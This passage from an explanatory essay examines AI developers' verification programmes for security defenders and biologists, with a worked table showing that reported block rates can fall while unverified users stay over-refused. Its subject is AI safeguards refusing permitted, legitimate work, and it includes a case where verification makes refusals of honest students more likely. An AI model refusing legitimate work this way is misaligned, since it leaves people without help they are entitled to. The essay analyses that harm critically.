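A competent defender could also be refused access because of a government's conduct rather than their own. An October version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, lists reasons for turning organisations away, including the local legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the technology or compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews applications for Specialized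 Access with the US government. Foreigners can still apply, since individuals can use passports and national identity cards, and the Glasswing expansion covered more than fifteen countries.

People who can't join may still get some of the benefit by buying products that use the model. Anthropic lets verified firms apply to offer such products for defensive work, provided customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Claude Security, Anthropic's own product for finding and fixing flaws in code, runs on Mythos. A small company could use a product like this to secure its software without getting an exploit-writing tool. This is probably the safest way to help excluded defenders, but they can't use it to answer questions the product's designers didn't anticipate.

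Decisions about access also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities. A security firm that waits months for approval may lose clients to one that was approved earlier, even if its staff are just as good.

### The people left in the general pool

Verification can make a developer's average block rate look much better without helping anyone who remains unverified. Suppose that, after the invented platform's update, users who account for half of the biologists' sessions and 60% of the defenders' sessions join a verification programme. The developer leaves the general safeguards unchanged and reports only on the general pool.

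| Group | Block rate | Sessions before | Blocked before | Sessions after | Blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 450 |
| Defenders | 40% | 2,000 | 800 | 800 | 320 |
| Clinicians | 2% | 3,000 | 60 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 0.1% | 94,000 | 94 | 94,000 | 94 |
| All | 1.9% before, 0.9% after | 100,000 | 1,854 | 98,300 | 924 |

The average falls by half because the most-blocked people have left the pool. If the developer now blocks only 5% of the verified users' 1,700 sessions, those users have 85 blocked sessions instead of 930. The biologists still in the pool continue to have 90% of their sessions blocked.

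Verification could even leave unverified users worse off. Suppose a developer blocks a kind of question when more than 1 in 100,000 are misuse. If the actual rate is 1 in 200,000, the developer answers them. But if 60% of the honest people who ask such questions become verified and none of the attackers do, the rate among the remaining questions rises to about 1 in 80,000, and the developer would block them all. An unverified student would then be refused an answer they could get before, because other people had verified.

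The developer may also feel less pressure to improve the general classifier once its largest customers no longer encounter it. To show whether this is happening, the developer could run the same legitimate requests through the general safeguards before and after the programme opens, and publish a separate block rate for unverified professionals.
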